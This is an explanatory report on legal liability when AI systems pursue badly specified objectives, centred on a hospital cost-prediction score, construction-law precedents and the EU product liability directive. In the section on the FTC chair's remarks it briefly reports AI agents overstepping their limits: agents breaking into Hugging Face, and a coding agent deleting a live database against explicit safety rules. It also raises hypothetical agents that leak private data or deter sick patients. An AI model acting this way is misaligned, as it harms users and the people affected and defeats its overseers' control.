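# Who Is Legally at Fault When an AI System Correctly Pursues a Badly Chosen Objective

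## How a system can work correctly and still do harm

An AI system that ranks, predicts or chooses pursues an objective, which is whatever people have set it to maximise or minimise. The objective can be a formula, a label to predict, a numerical target or an instruction in plain language. The person or organisation that chooses the objective (the objective-setter) is often not the one that makes the system (the builder). Sometimes the system does exactly what its builder made it to do but still harms people because the objective was wrong. A court could then make the objective-setter bear the loss, or the builder, as the maker of a faulty product. It could also consider how carefully each of them behaved, or split the loss between them. Legislators can assign duties before any harm occurs, as the European Union did in its AI Act for the "providers" who develop systems and the "deployers"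 who use them.

When a system does harm by correctly pursuing a wrong objective, the cause is a specification error. This differs from a malfunction, where the system fails to do what it was built to do, and from misuse, where someone uses a working system for a purpose it does not suit. The Epic Sepsis Model, an alert that ran in hundreds of US hospitals, is a clear example of malfunction. Its objective, catching sepsis, was sound, but in a check against 38,455 hospital stays it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and about 88% of its alerts were false, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. A hospital that used the same alert to decide which patients to send home would be misusing it.

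Specification errors are hard to address under any liability rule that requires a malfunction. A person who sues over a malfunction can use the difference between what the system did and what its maker intended as evidence. With a specification error there is no such difference, and the system passes accuracy tests, which helps the defendant. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for health organisations, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) contrast this kind of error with that of the pulse oximeter, a device that estimates blood oxygen from light passing through the skin. The device is designed to measure the right quantity but does so less accurately in Black patients, probably because its makers trained it mainly on White ones. Basic checks can catch that problem, but they warn that no basic check will reveal that an algorithm is predicting the wrong thing, since it may do so very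 accurately. In their work with dozens of organisations, algorithms aimed at the wrong target were far more common than those that had the right target but missed it.

### The cost score

Many US health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals buy software to rank patients for them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, October 2019) reported how one such product had worked at a large academic hospital. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, which the insurer UnitedHealth Group sells through its subsidiary Optum.

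The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims (age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race) to predict their total medical spending the following year. A score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the programme, and a score above the 55th triggered a prompt for the patient's doctor to consider it.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with how ill they turned out to be. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Yet the score predicted spending about equally well for both groups. Among the top 5% by score, the next year's costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The health system spends $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic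 conditions, so a model that predicted cost accurately was bound to understate Black patients' needs. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of it doesn't explain the gap. The researchers point instead to transport, jobs and child care that get in the way of appointments, lower trust in the health system, and doctors who treat Black patients differently.

Black patients made up 17.7% of those the score put forward automatically. To estimate what an unbiased ranking would look like, the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5%. That is the study's headline figure, but it describes an idealised ranking that no hospital could have bought, because it uses patients' actual health in the year the score was meant to predict.

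In a more practical test, the researchers changed the label. They trained three new models in the same way on this hospital's patients and looked at who ranked in the top 3% under each.

| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
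| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three labels are defensible, and each model predicts the other two outcomes passably well. The Black share of the selected group still nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom.

Cost was an understandable choice. Saving money was part of the programme's purpose, and the Society of Actuaries scored the ten most widely used algorithms of this type on cost prediction when it reviewed them. But Obermeyer and colleagues note that care management works mostly by preventing acute crises, and that it increases some other kinds of spending, such as primary care. Avoidable cost was therefore arguably a better label, even for a buyer who cared only about money.

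### Why a stronger optimiser can make a wrong objective worse

Whether a slightly wrong objective does only slight harm depends on how strongly the system optimizes for it. A measured score equals the real aim plus some gap between the two. A system that picks the highest scores from a large pool is selecting partly for the real aim and partly for a large gap. As it gets better at finding high scores, it finds more cases where the score exceeds the real aim. With the cost score, those cases are the patients who receive a lot of expensive care relative to how ill they are.

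Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved a version of this for prediction. Take a model that predicts a proxy, such as cost, and give it additional inputs. Its average squared error on the true outcome, such as illness, then changes by

V − 2C

where V is the extra variation in the proxy that the new inputs let the model explain, and C is the average covariance between the richer prediction and the true outcome among people who look the same on the old inputs. V is never negative. If the proxy were the true outcome, C would equal V and the error would fall by V, which is the familiar case where more data helps. If C is less than half of V, the error on the true outcome grows while the model gets better at predicting the proxy.

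One example is a model that uses arrest as a proxy for crime. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer to build up the same record there. Adding neighbourhood to the model correctly raises that person's predicted chance of arrest, but also wrongly makes them look more dangerous.

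Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then returned to the hospital case, using synthetic records that Obermeyer's team had released to mimic the real ones. They trained one cost model on 150 inputs, including past spending and demographics, and another on only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size the smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have three or more chronic diseases, and it enrolled more Black patients. They tested only one way of strengthening an optimiser, which was to give a predictor more inputs. And when the proxy differs from the truth only by random noise, more information generally still helps.

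### The response to the findings

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the model but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

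In public, UnitedHealth said the study had confirmed that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", as the Star Tribune reported. That is close to a textbook description of a specification error, offered as a defence. The company also hinted at misuse. In Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, it described the score as one data element among many, the most important being the doctor's knowledge of the patient. An industry analyst, Cynthia Burghard, asked in the same article whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital had used it. (She also called the product rules-based and not AI, which makes no difference to the problem with its target.)

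The hospital's data count against the view that misuse of the score caused the harm. Doctors there had a say in who was enrolled, and 19.2% of the patients in the programme were Black. In a simulation that ignored the doctors and enrolled patients at random within each band of the score, the figure was 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%. The manufacturer's rerun also showed that the gap was in the score itself, regardless of how any one hospital used it.

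New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth that October, telling it to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. In February 2024, Obermeyer (2024) testified to the US Senate Finance Committee, in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, that many of the biased algorithms were still in use and that many developers of cost predictors claimed to predict "health needs". Three months later, the US health department published a rule that bars discrimination through "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024). The rule applies to organisations that run health programmes, including hospitals. The American College of Radiology explained that they must make reasonable efforts to identify where they use such tools, but noted that the department's plans for enforcement had become unclear. A federal court has since voided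 the rule's gender-identity provisions, though the department maintains that the core protections remain in effect (HHS, 2026). Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, sees federal requirements narrowing and argues that the hospital leaders who decide what to buy have the most direct leverage.

### Who set the objective?

In the real case, the vendor chose what the score would predict, and the hospital bought the finished score. A simplified version is more useful for testing legal rules because the party making that choice can vary. In this version, a public hospital asks a software firm to rank patients for extra care, and the firm ranks them by predicted cost. The hospital may have written "predicted cost" into the contract. It may instead have asked for "the patients who need help most", and the firm chose cost. Or the firm's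 standard product may have predicted cost, and nobody discussed it.

Even when every email is in evidence, more than one party may have set the objective. The hospital had an aim, which others had shaped. In the American case, the Star Tribune noted, hospitals had signed contracts with insurers that shifted the financial risk of expensive patients to the hospitals. The firm then had to turn the aim into something measurable. No dataset has a column for future health needs, as Obermeyer told the senators, so a developer must pick a stand-in, and here the whole industry had already picked the same one.

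Default settings can also determine the objective. A hospital that switches on a model inside its existing records software accepts the vendor's target. Such hospitals also seem less likely to check it. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* describes a survey in which hospitals that evaluated their models locally were more often those that had built them in-house. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) reports that 79% of the hospitals with predictive models in the same research used them for the purpose discussed here, finding high-risk outpatients for follow-up. Finally, the people who run the system give it their own instructions. The 97th-percentile cut-off determined how much a small difference in predicted cost mattered, and with a system that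 takes requests in ordinary language, the user may state the whole objective.

People at one layer often do not know what happened at another. The *Playbook* by Obermeyer and colleagues includes a worked scenario in which the head of a population health team calls the software a "risk engine" and, when asked which variable it predicts, answers "risk". The developer's promotional materials show that it predicts cost. Better tools may help. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) tested a method called AEquity. The method needed only 1,024 patient records to identify the least biased of three labels, including total cost, but someone still had to come up with the labels to compare.

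### Legal terms

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) discusses this situation as the "problem of many hands" and separates causing a harm from being legally liable for it. The firm, the hospital and the insurers all helped to cause the ranking. The software cannot be liable, since no legal system treats it as a person. Tort law, the rules under which one party compensates another for harm even if they have no contract, determines which of the others must pay. A patient whom the hospital passed over will rarely have a contract with the software firm.

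*Negligence* is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. In the hospital example, the patient must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and took less care than a reasonable person doing the same job would have. The parties would argue over whether a careful firm or hospital would have asked if spending tracks need equally well for everyone.

*Strict liability* is liability without proof of carelessness. The patient still has to prove the harm, its cause and, in a product case, a defect.

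A *defect* is the failing in a product that triggers product liability. EU law defines it as a lack of the safety that people are entitled to expect. American courts recognize several kinds of defect, including manufacturing defects, where the item departs from its design, and design defects, where the design itself is unreasonably unsafe. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) thinks tort law can handle AI with targeted refinements, but accepts that the distinction between these two kinds fits AI poorly. He proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. His proposal probably would not cover the cost score, because its data recorded spending accurately.

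*Causation* is the link between what the defendant did and the harm. Porter and colleagues adopt a test under which a cause is a necessary part of a set of conditions that are together sufficient for the outcome, so both the firm's label and the hospital's cut-off can be causes. It is harder for the patient to prove that a better ranking would have led to an offer of extra care, and that the care would have prevented the injury. Obermeyer's team measured who was selected but did not follow what happened to the people left out.

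*Joint and several liability* lets the victim recover the whole loss from any one of the liable parties. A patient who lost $100,000 could claim all of it from the hospital, even if the court thought the firm was more to blame. Under other rules, each party pays only its own share.

*Recourse* is the right of a party that has paid the victim to recover a share from another liable party. After paying the $100,000, the hospital could seek the firm's share from the firm. If the firm has gone bankrupt, or the hospital gave up that right in the purchase contract, the hospital pays the full amount.

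## The case for holding the party that chose the objective liable

Suppose the hospital wrote "predicted cost" into its contract, and the software firm delivered a model that predicts cost very accurately. The simplest rule would make the hospital compensate the patients whom the ranking harmed. The hospital chose the measure, and it knew what the care programme was for, so it was well placed to notice that spending and need can diverge. It also keeps any savings, and a party that keeps the gains from a choice has a weak claim to pass on the losses. The firm may know a great deal about cost data, but it doesn't know what this hospital most wants from the programme, and it could not have delivered a model that predicted something else without breaking the contract.

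Without such liability, organisations could also use AI systems to evade responsibility. A manager who ordered staff to offer extra nursing to the most expensive patients first would have to answer for that policy. If the manager could give the same order to a ranking system and blame the system, organisations would have a reason to use software for their most questionable decisions. This argument applies even when the party that chose the objective knew no more than the builder, so it is harder to rebut than the argument from knowledge.

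Under this rule, the liable party can be the vendor rather than the customer. In the real cost-score case, the vendor set the objective by choosing the label. The firm also set the objective in the version of the example where the hospital asked for "the patients who need help most" and the firm translated that into cost.

### Ferguson's remarks on tools and instructions

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces US federal consumer protection law, supports this idea. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, Ferguson said at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the same speech he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" for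 as long as he is chairman. He also said that when AI companies had described systems slipping out of human control, the audit trails (logs of instructions and actions) later showed the systems doing what someone had told them to do.

Over the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wanted lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, though experts doubted that US law covered rogue agents. Ferguson also said it was too early for new laws. According to Hennis (2026) in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, Ferguson thought the FTC might already be able to act against AI developers using its power over businesses that keep data breaches secret. Within a week, news reports confirmed that the FTC had opened a formal investigation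 into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for safety.

These were conference remarks, and no rule, statute or court decision backed them. Even if they were official FTC policy, they would do little for a patient the hospital passed over, because private individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act.

Listeners also disagreed about whom the FTC chair meant. Hennis says Reuters took him to mean developers who instruct agents. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) presented the speech as a warning to businesses that use agents. Hennis thinks the reasoning applies to whoever gave the instruction, often a team inside the company that deploys the agent. But an agent usually takes instructions from several people. In Brinsa's example, an employee asks an agent to resolve a customer's complaint, expecting a draft reply. The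 employer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the application's developer has set it to send messages without confirmation. If the agent then discloses private information, no single person told it to do so.

Ferguson's record on toolmakers fits his speech. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. Brinsa explains that Ferguson would hold the provider of a tool with lawful and unlawful uses liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will break the law with it. The FTC set the Rytr order aside in December 2025, observing that "almost all tools have both legal and illegal uses" (quoted in Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reads the decision as a signal that the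 agency won't restrict AI tools broadly just because someone could misuse them. But the decision protects a model's developer less than it first seems to, because Rytr was about customers who might set out to deceive. A hospital that picks cost as the target in good faith isn't misusing anything, and the developer knows exactly what the target is.

Audit trails also have limits as evidence. Zweifel-Keegan expects that companies will in effect need logs showing who authorised a task, what permissions they granted and what limits they enforced. Such logs would show who entered "predicted cost", but they would be much less useful for establishing whether that person understood what cost left out. Some incidents also don't match Ferguson's description. Brinsa recounts how a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, deleted the live database in April 2026 even though the company had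 given it explicit safety rules. Because the agent broke its instructions, a rule that assigns liability to whoever gave the instructions provides no clear answer.

Some laws also fit the objective-setter poorly. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the main US hacking statute requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer, as Zweifel-Keegan reports. Someone who gave an agent a badly chosen goal without wanting a break-in lacks that intent. Specification errors are almost always unintended, so holding the objective-setter liable requires law that does not depend on intent, such as a rule that American construction law has had for more than a century.

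### The dry dock in Brooklyn

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Spearin* (1918). Spearin, a contractor, agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard for $757,800. A six-foot brick sewer crossed the site. The government's plans required him to move a section of it and specified the new section's location, dimensions and materials. He followed the plans exactly, and the government accepted the work.

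About a year later, heavy rain coincided with a high tide. The new section burst and water flooded the excavation. A dam about five feet high, inside a larger connecting sewer, had diverted most of the water into Spearin's section. The dam was not on the plans, and the officials in charge of the contract did not know about it. They did know that the sewers sometimes overflowed, but nobody had told Spearin.

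Repairing the sewer would have cost an estimated $3,875. Spearin refused to resume work unless the government took responsibility for the damage and either made the sewers safe or accepted liability for future floods. After fifteen months of investigation and correspondence, the Navy cancelled the contract. The Supreme Court upheld a judgment of $141,180.86 for Spearin, which included $60,000 for lost profit.

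Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that when the government prescribed the character, dimensions and location of the sewer, it gave an implied warranty that a sewer built that way would be adequate. (An implied warranty is an unwritten promise that courts read into a contract.) The contract required Spearin to examine the site, check the plans and take responsibility for the work until completion, but Brandeis held that these general clauses did not defeat the warranty. Spearin had to check the plans for discrepancies, but he did not have to judge whether they would achieve their purpose.

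Much of this reasoning would help a software firm. The Navy lost even though its officials had not known about the dam, so a hospital that sincerely believed spending tracked need could also lose. A standard clause in which the firm promises to "review the customer's requirements" probably would not mean that the firm had guaranteed the hospital's target.

The rule is still in force. Loulakis and McLaughlin (2021), writing for civil engineers, call it the pillar of American construction law, though Texas refused for years to adopt it. In 2025, the federal appeals court that hears many government contract disputes again quoted the U.S. Supreme Court's wording of the rule.

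### When an injured person sues the builder

The Spearin case was about which party to a contract bears a loss. FindLaw's *The Applicability of the Spearin Doctrine* explains that a contractor is not liable "to the owner" for damage that results solely from the owner's faulty plans. A patient who sues the software firm has no contract with it, so the firm needs a defence in tort.

In American tort law, a contractor or manufacturer that followed someone else's plans may have a defence, which this report calls the specification defence. Its usual source is section 404 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law that judges often follow. Under comment a to that section, a contractor has no duty to outsiders to judge the plans a customer hired him to carry out. He may rely on them unless they are so obviously dangerous that no competent contractor would follow them. In 1995,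 the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire described the same rule for manufacturers, calling it the "contract specification defense". The manufacturer must show that it followed someone else's plans and took no part in the design, according to MGC Law's *It's All in the Details*. The defence does not cover manufacturing defects.

The exception for obvious danger would probably not have applied to the cost score before October 2019. The whole industry predicted cost, so a competent firm had little reason to see the target as dangerous. Since Obermeyer's team published its findings, a firm that accepts "predicted cost" for a care programme without question has had a weaker defence. Whether the exception applies therefore depends on what the industry knows. The builder is best protected when everyone is making the same mistake, and the objective-setter then bears the loss alone.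 No American court seems to have settled how the defence applies to an AI system's objective, and the best-known litigation over scoring software, about screening tenants, mainly concerned discrimination law.

Courts broadly accept the defence against a claim of negligence, since a builder who sensibly relied on the customer's plans was not careless. They disagree about whether it also applies to strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness. In *Jackson v. City of Franklin* (1988), the Ohio Court of Appeals applied the defence to both kinds of claim against a contractor who had built a swimming pool to another party's design. In *Spangler v. Kranco Inc.* (1973), a federal appeals court similarly wrote that the rule holding manufacturers liable for their products does not apply to goods made to the purchaser's plans, unless the plans are obviously too dangerous to follow.

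The best-known decision on the other side is the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Michalko v. Cooke Color and Chemical Corp* (1982). Eleanor Michalko made airport lighting transformers for Elastimold, which had told her to hold strips of rubber in place with her left hand while she started a 35-ton press with her right. In December 1973 the press amputated her left hand. Another company, Cubby, had rebuilt the press to Elastimold's drawings, which showed no safety devices. Cubby knew the press was dangerous without them but assumed Elastimold would add them. It also had a policy of not questioning missing guards unless it was building a complete machine.

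The trial judge dismissed her claim, partly because Cubby had followed its customer's exact specifications. The New Jersey Supreme Court reversed. It reasoned that strict liability depends on whether the product was reasonably safe, and that courts treat the defendant as if it had known of the danger. Once a court finds the product dangerous, the defendant's lack of fault is irrelevant. Cubby did know of the danger, so it might also have lost under the exception for obviously dangerous plans, but the court's reasoning would also cover a builder that didn't know of the danger.

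The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit reached the opposite result on similar facts in *Hatch v. Trail King Industries, Inc.* (2011). Advanced Drainage Systems, a maker of plastic pipe, designed a trailer with hydraulic side gates. Trail King won the contract by competitive bidding and built about 350 of the trailers. In 2007 a gate fell on Dean Hatch, a driver for the pipe company, and left him paralysed from the chest down. He argued that an inexpensive safety chain or a longer, spring-loaded pin would have prevented the accident. The pipe company had dictated the position of the existing pin. It had also declined to buy a kit that Trail King offered in 2005 to stop gates from crashing down when the hydraulics failed.

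The trial judge told the jury that a mere fabricator was not liable unless the defect was so obvious that a reasonable fabricator would have rejected the design. He gave a similar instruction on implied warranty, which in Massachusetts serves largely the same purpose as strict liability. The warranty did not bind the fabricator if a sophisticated purchaser had "complete control" of the specifications and bore significant responsibility for the defect. The jury found for Trail King, and the appeals court upheld the verdict. The federal judges had no Massachusetts decision on point, so they were predicting how state law would develop, and a Massachusetts court could still disagree.

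MGC Law puts New Jersey, Kansas, Texas and Wisconsin in the minority that rejects the defence in strict liability, and notes that some states, such as Mississippi and North Carolina, have not addressed the question. The disagreement is about the purpose of strict liability. Who drew the plans matters a great deal if the purpose is to put the loss on whoever created the danger, but not if it is to make whoever supplies an unsafe product pay for the injuries.

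The courts' choice also affects whether the victim has anyone left to sue. Michalko and Hatch both sued the builder, but in each case the employer had written the specifications. The First Circuit remarked that Hatch may have been unable to sue his employer, because workers' compensation can be an injured employee's only remedy against an employer. If a court allows the defence in such a case, the victim can't recover from the builder or sue the party most to blame. Many public hospitals in the United States have some immunity, but a patient can usually sue a hospital, so the defence is easier to justify for the software firm than it was for Trail King.

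### Whether an objective is a specification of the right kind

The builders in these cases worked from a design specification, which sets the means: dimensions, materials, the position of a pin. A performance specification states a result and leaves the means to the builder, and American courts usually deny Spearin's protection to a builder who worked from one. Brandeis drew this contrast in 1918, writing that a contractor who promises a result for a fixed price bears the risk of unforeseen difficulties. The risk that the sewers would prove inadequate, he added, "might have rested upon Spearin" if the contract had not specified how to relocate one. Building Enclosure's *The Implied Warranty of Constructability* also distinguishes design-build projects, where the contractor produces the design.

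An objective looks much more like a performance specification than a design specification. A hospital that asks for an accurate prediction of next year's cost does not dictate the type of model, the inputs or the training method. If courts applied the distinction to AI unchanged, the firm would lose its protection in nearly every case, because the reason to use an optimizer is to leave the means to the system.

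However, the performance rule deals with a builder who fails to deliver the promised result, whereas in a specification error the builder delivers it. If the Navy had ordered a dock for ships up to 500 feet long and later needed to repair longer ones, nobody would have blamed the contractor for the dock's length, even if the Navy had left every detail of construction to him. It is more useful to ask whose choice led to the harm than which kind of specification the contract contained. When the customer chose the wrong target, Spearin's logic favours the builder under either kind.

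That answer works only if the harm caused by the target can be separated from the harm caused by the means, and with a strong optimizer it often can't. In the experiment by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, two models pursued the same cost target, but the one with fewer inputs found more of the patients who went on to be seriously ill. The builder normally chooses the inputs, so a firm told to predict cost could do more or less harm while following its instructions. An agent has far more freedom than these models. One told by a hospital to "reduce readmissions" could arrange better follow-up care or discourage sick people from coming back, and the hospital hasn't specified either. The builder's claim that it only followed instructions is weak in this case, since it decided which methods the agent could use.

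In *Cumberland Farms*, a Massachusetts case that the First Circuit discussed in *Hatch*, a contractor laid a brick floor in a dairy plant to the buyer's specifications. The contractor had recommended expansion joints, but the buyer refused, and the floor failed because it had none. The buyer could not hold the contractor to an implied warranty. A firm that proposed predicting illness but built a cost model because the hospital insisted would be in much the same position.

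The court in *Johnson Insulation* reached the opposite result. Massachusetts had specified asbestos materials for its buildings and later sued the supplier for the cost of removing them. The court held that the state's specifications were not "so detailed, precise, and complete" as to exclude the warranty, and noted that the products were ordinary commercial goods, not designed for the state. A hospital that buys a standard product with cost as its default target resembles this buyer. So does a hospital that asks for "the patients who need help most", because the firm then makes the decisive choice. A firm might try to strengthen its position by asking the hospital to pick from a menu of targets. That would be some evidence of who chose, but picking from the seller's list falls well short of the "complete control" in *Hatch*.

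These distinctions give both sides a reason to act strategically. A customer warrants only what it prescribes, so a cautious hospital might describe its needs vaguely and leave the firm to choose the measure. The firm would want the hospital to sign off on a precise target. Neither move requires anyone to check whether the target is any good. The rule is meant to hold the party that chooses the objective responsible, so it is a serious weakness that careful lawyers can change who appears to have chosen it.

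### The European defence for component makers

EU law has a narrower defence. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers liable without fault for defective products, including software, from 9 December 2026. The defence in Article 11(1)(f) is only for component makers, who must prove that the defect is attributable to the design of the product containing the component or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. The directive's 1985 predecessor had nearly the same defence. Unlike the American rule, the article has no exception for obviously dangerous instructions, though the directive leaves fault-based claims to national law.

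The defence could help some AI builders. Suppose a company that sells medical records software orders a risk model from a specialist firm, tells the firm to make the model predict cost, and builds the model into its own product. Under the directive, software can be a component of another product. If a court found the result defective because the model was designed to predict cost, the specialist firm could rely on the company's instruction as a defence, and the records company would remain liable.

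The article does not fit a firm that sells finished ranking software to a hospital, which then sets the target, because the software is the whole product and the hospital is a user. The firm might reply that the hospital is also a manufacturer, since the directive's definition includes anyone who has a product designed or manufactured. That reading has some force where the hospital commissioned a custom system, but it would only give the patient a second defendant. To use the defence, the firm would still have to show that its software was one part of a larger product, such as a triage system that the hospital had assembled from several suppliers' software.

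Liability is harder to assign with general-purpose models. If a company builds a medical assistant on another firm's language model, the company is plausibly the manufacturer of the assistant, and the model is plausibly a component. The company sets the objective by writing a prompt. But Article 11(1)(f) refers to instructions that one manufacturer gives to another, and a prompt goes to the model, whose maker may never see it. The maker would do better to argue that the prompt is part of the assistant's design, which the article also covers. It would still have to prove that the prompt caused the defect, and that the model did not respond unsafely to a reasonable prompt.

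The maker of finished software also cannot easily argue that a user's bad objective falls outside its responsibility. Under the directive, courts assess safety in light of reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. A firm that lets customers choose any target can foresee that some will choose badly, and under the directive a warning is not enough to make a defective product safe.

The American cases help explain why the European defence is narrow. When a component maker escapes liability, the injured person can normally still sue the manufacturer of the finished product without proving fault. Hatch had no such alternative. If the EU extended the defence to objectives set by users, a patient could lose a claim against the firm and then have to prove that the hospital was careless. As the defence stands, the firm has to compensate the patient first and can then try to recover the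 money from the hospital, through an indemnity in the sales contract or under national rules on recourse.

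## The case for holding the builder liable: product liability

Holding the objective-setter liable invites disputes over who chose the objective. Product liability mostly avoids these disputes, because the software firm is liable if it sold a defective ranking that injures a patient, no matter who chose "predicted cost" as the objective.

The best argument for holding the builder liable is that the same mistake recurs across its sales. A hospital buys a ranking system every few years and knows only its own patients. The manufacturer of the real cost score had data on millions of patients, and one careful test of the score's target would have been relevant to nearly every sale. By correcting the error, the manufacturer could have protected patients at every hospital that used the score, while a hospital that found it could have protected only its own.

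Builders can also make it harder to set a bad objective. Before a ranking is used, the software could compare the scores with patients' diagnoses and list the sick people it would leave out. An agent's maker could require a doctor's approval before the agent contacts patients. A hospital usually can't add such features to someone else's product.

Finally, a builder can spread the cost of compensation through its prices. For example, a firm that expects to pay $2 million a year in compensation and has 200 hospital customers can add $10,000 to each annual licence. If most claims come from rankings based on predicted cost, the firm can charge more for those, which gives hospitals a reason to reconsider using them. But it can set prices this way only if it knows what target each customer has chosen. The firm knows the target of a ranking model, but often doesn't know what target a customer has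 given a general-purpose agent.

The rule also has drawbacks. A hospital that never pays damages for choosing a bad target has less reason to choose a good one, unless the builder can recover the money from it afterwards. A builder worried about liability might also withdraw targets that are useful to competent users. The case for builder liability is therefore strongest for standard products with a few possible targets, and weakest for systems that accept any instruction.

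### What the EU directive covers

EU lawmakers wrote the 1985 product liability directive with physical goods in mind, which left doubt about whether it covered software. Directive 2024/2853 clearly covers software, whether it runs on the hospital's computers or in the cloud. Manufacturers include a company that is the "provider" of an AI system under the AI Act, a company that puts its brand on someone else's system, and a hospital that builds a ranking model for its own use. Public funding gives no exemption, but the directive excludes free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially.

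A software firm might argue that its score is information, which does not count as a product, and that the hospital was free to ignore it. The firm could cite a 2021 ruling under the old directive, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had printed harmful advice about treating pain with horseradish. The firm's argument is unconvincing for a score that puts patients forward automatically, and the new directive's preamble names AI systems among its examples of software.

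A hospital can also take on a manufacturer's liability under Article 8(2), which covers anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. Where safety law sets no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the hazard or increases the risk. A hospital that retrained an illness model to predict cost would probably meet this test. If it picked cost from the vendor's settings menu, it probably would not, because the vendor had foreseen the choice.

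The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Read literally, neither it nor the 1985 directive covers products placed on the market that day, because the 1985 directive still applies only to those placed on the market "before" that date. Hungary's law covers products from 9 December onwards. A ranking system sold earlier stays under the old rules until an update substantially modifies it.

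Directives take effect through national laws, and many governments are late. In June, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary as finished and found no significant progress in 13 of the 27 member states, including France, Spain and Poland. Germany has since caught up. The Bundestag scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and the new law applies from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). A Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill on 19 November, but its proposed start date is 1 January 2027, after the deadline (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). As of 4 December, Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). A patient normally can't enforce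 a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that is late, a claim against the software firm would still depend on existing national law.

### Whether a score that works as ordered can be defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. What the public is entitled to expect may differ from what the hospital expected when it signed the contract. Courts consider all the circumstances, including those listed in the directive, such as the product's presentation and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, any ability to keep learning after sale, and the needs of the people it is meant for.

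A patient would first argue that the firm sold the system to help choose who gets extra care, and that the public can expect such a system not to pass over sicker people in favour of healthier people who spend more. The patient could add a factor that was not in the 1985 directive. When a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, courts take into account its failure to do so. The preamble gives the example of a smoke alarm. A ranking that leaves out people who are heading for a medical crisis resembles an alarm that doesn't ring, because care management works mostly by preventing such crises.

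The firm has good defenses. The directive concerns safety, which its preamble distinguishes from fitness for use. A ranking that sends nurses to the wrong people may be a poor tool without being dangerous, and the patients it passes over keep their ordinary care. A better product's existence also doesn't by itself make this one defective, so the patient can't win just by pointing to a model that predicts illness. Cost predictions have legitimate uses, such as budgeting. If the firm sold a cost predictor and the hospital treated it as a measure of need, the firm could argue that its product was safe and the hospital misapplied it.

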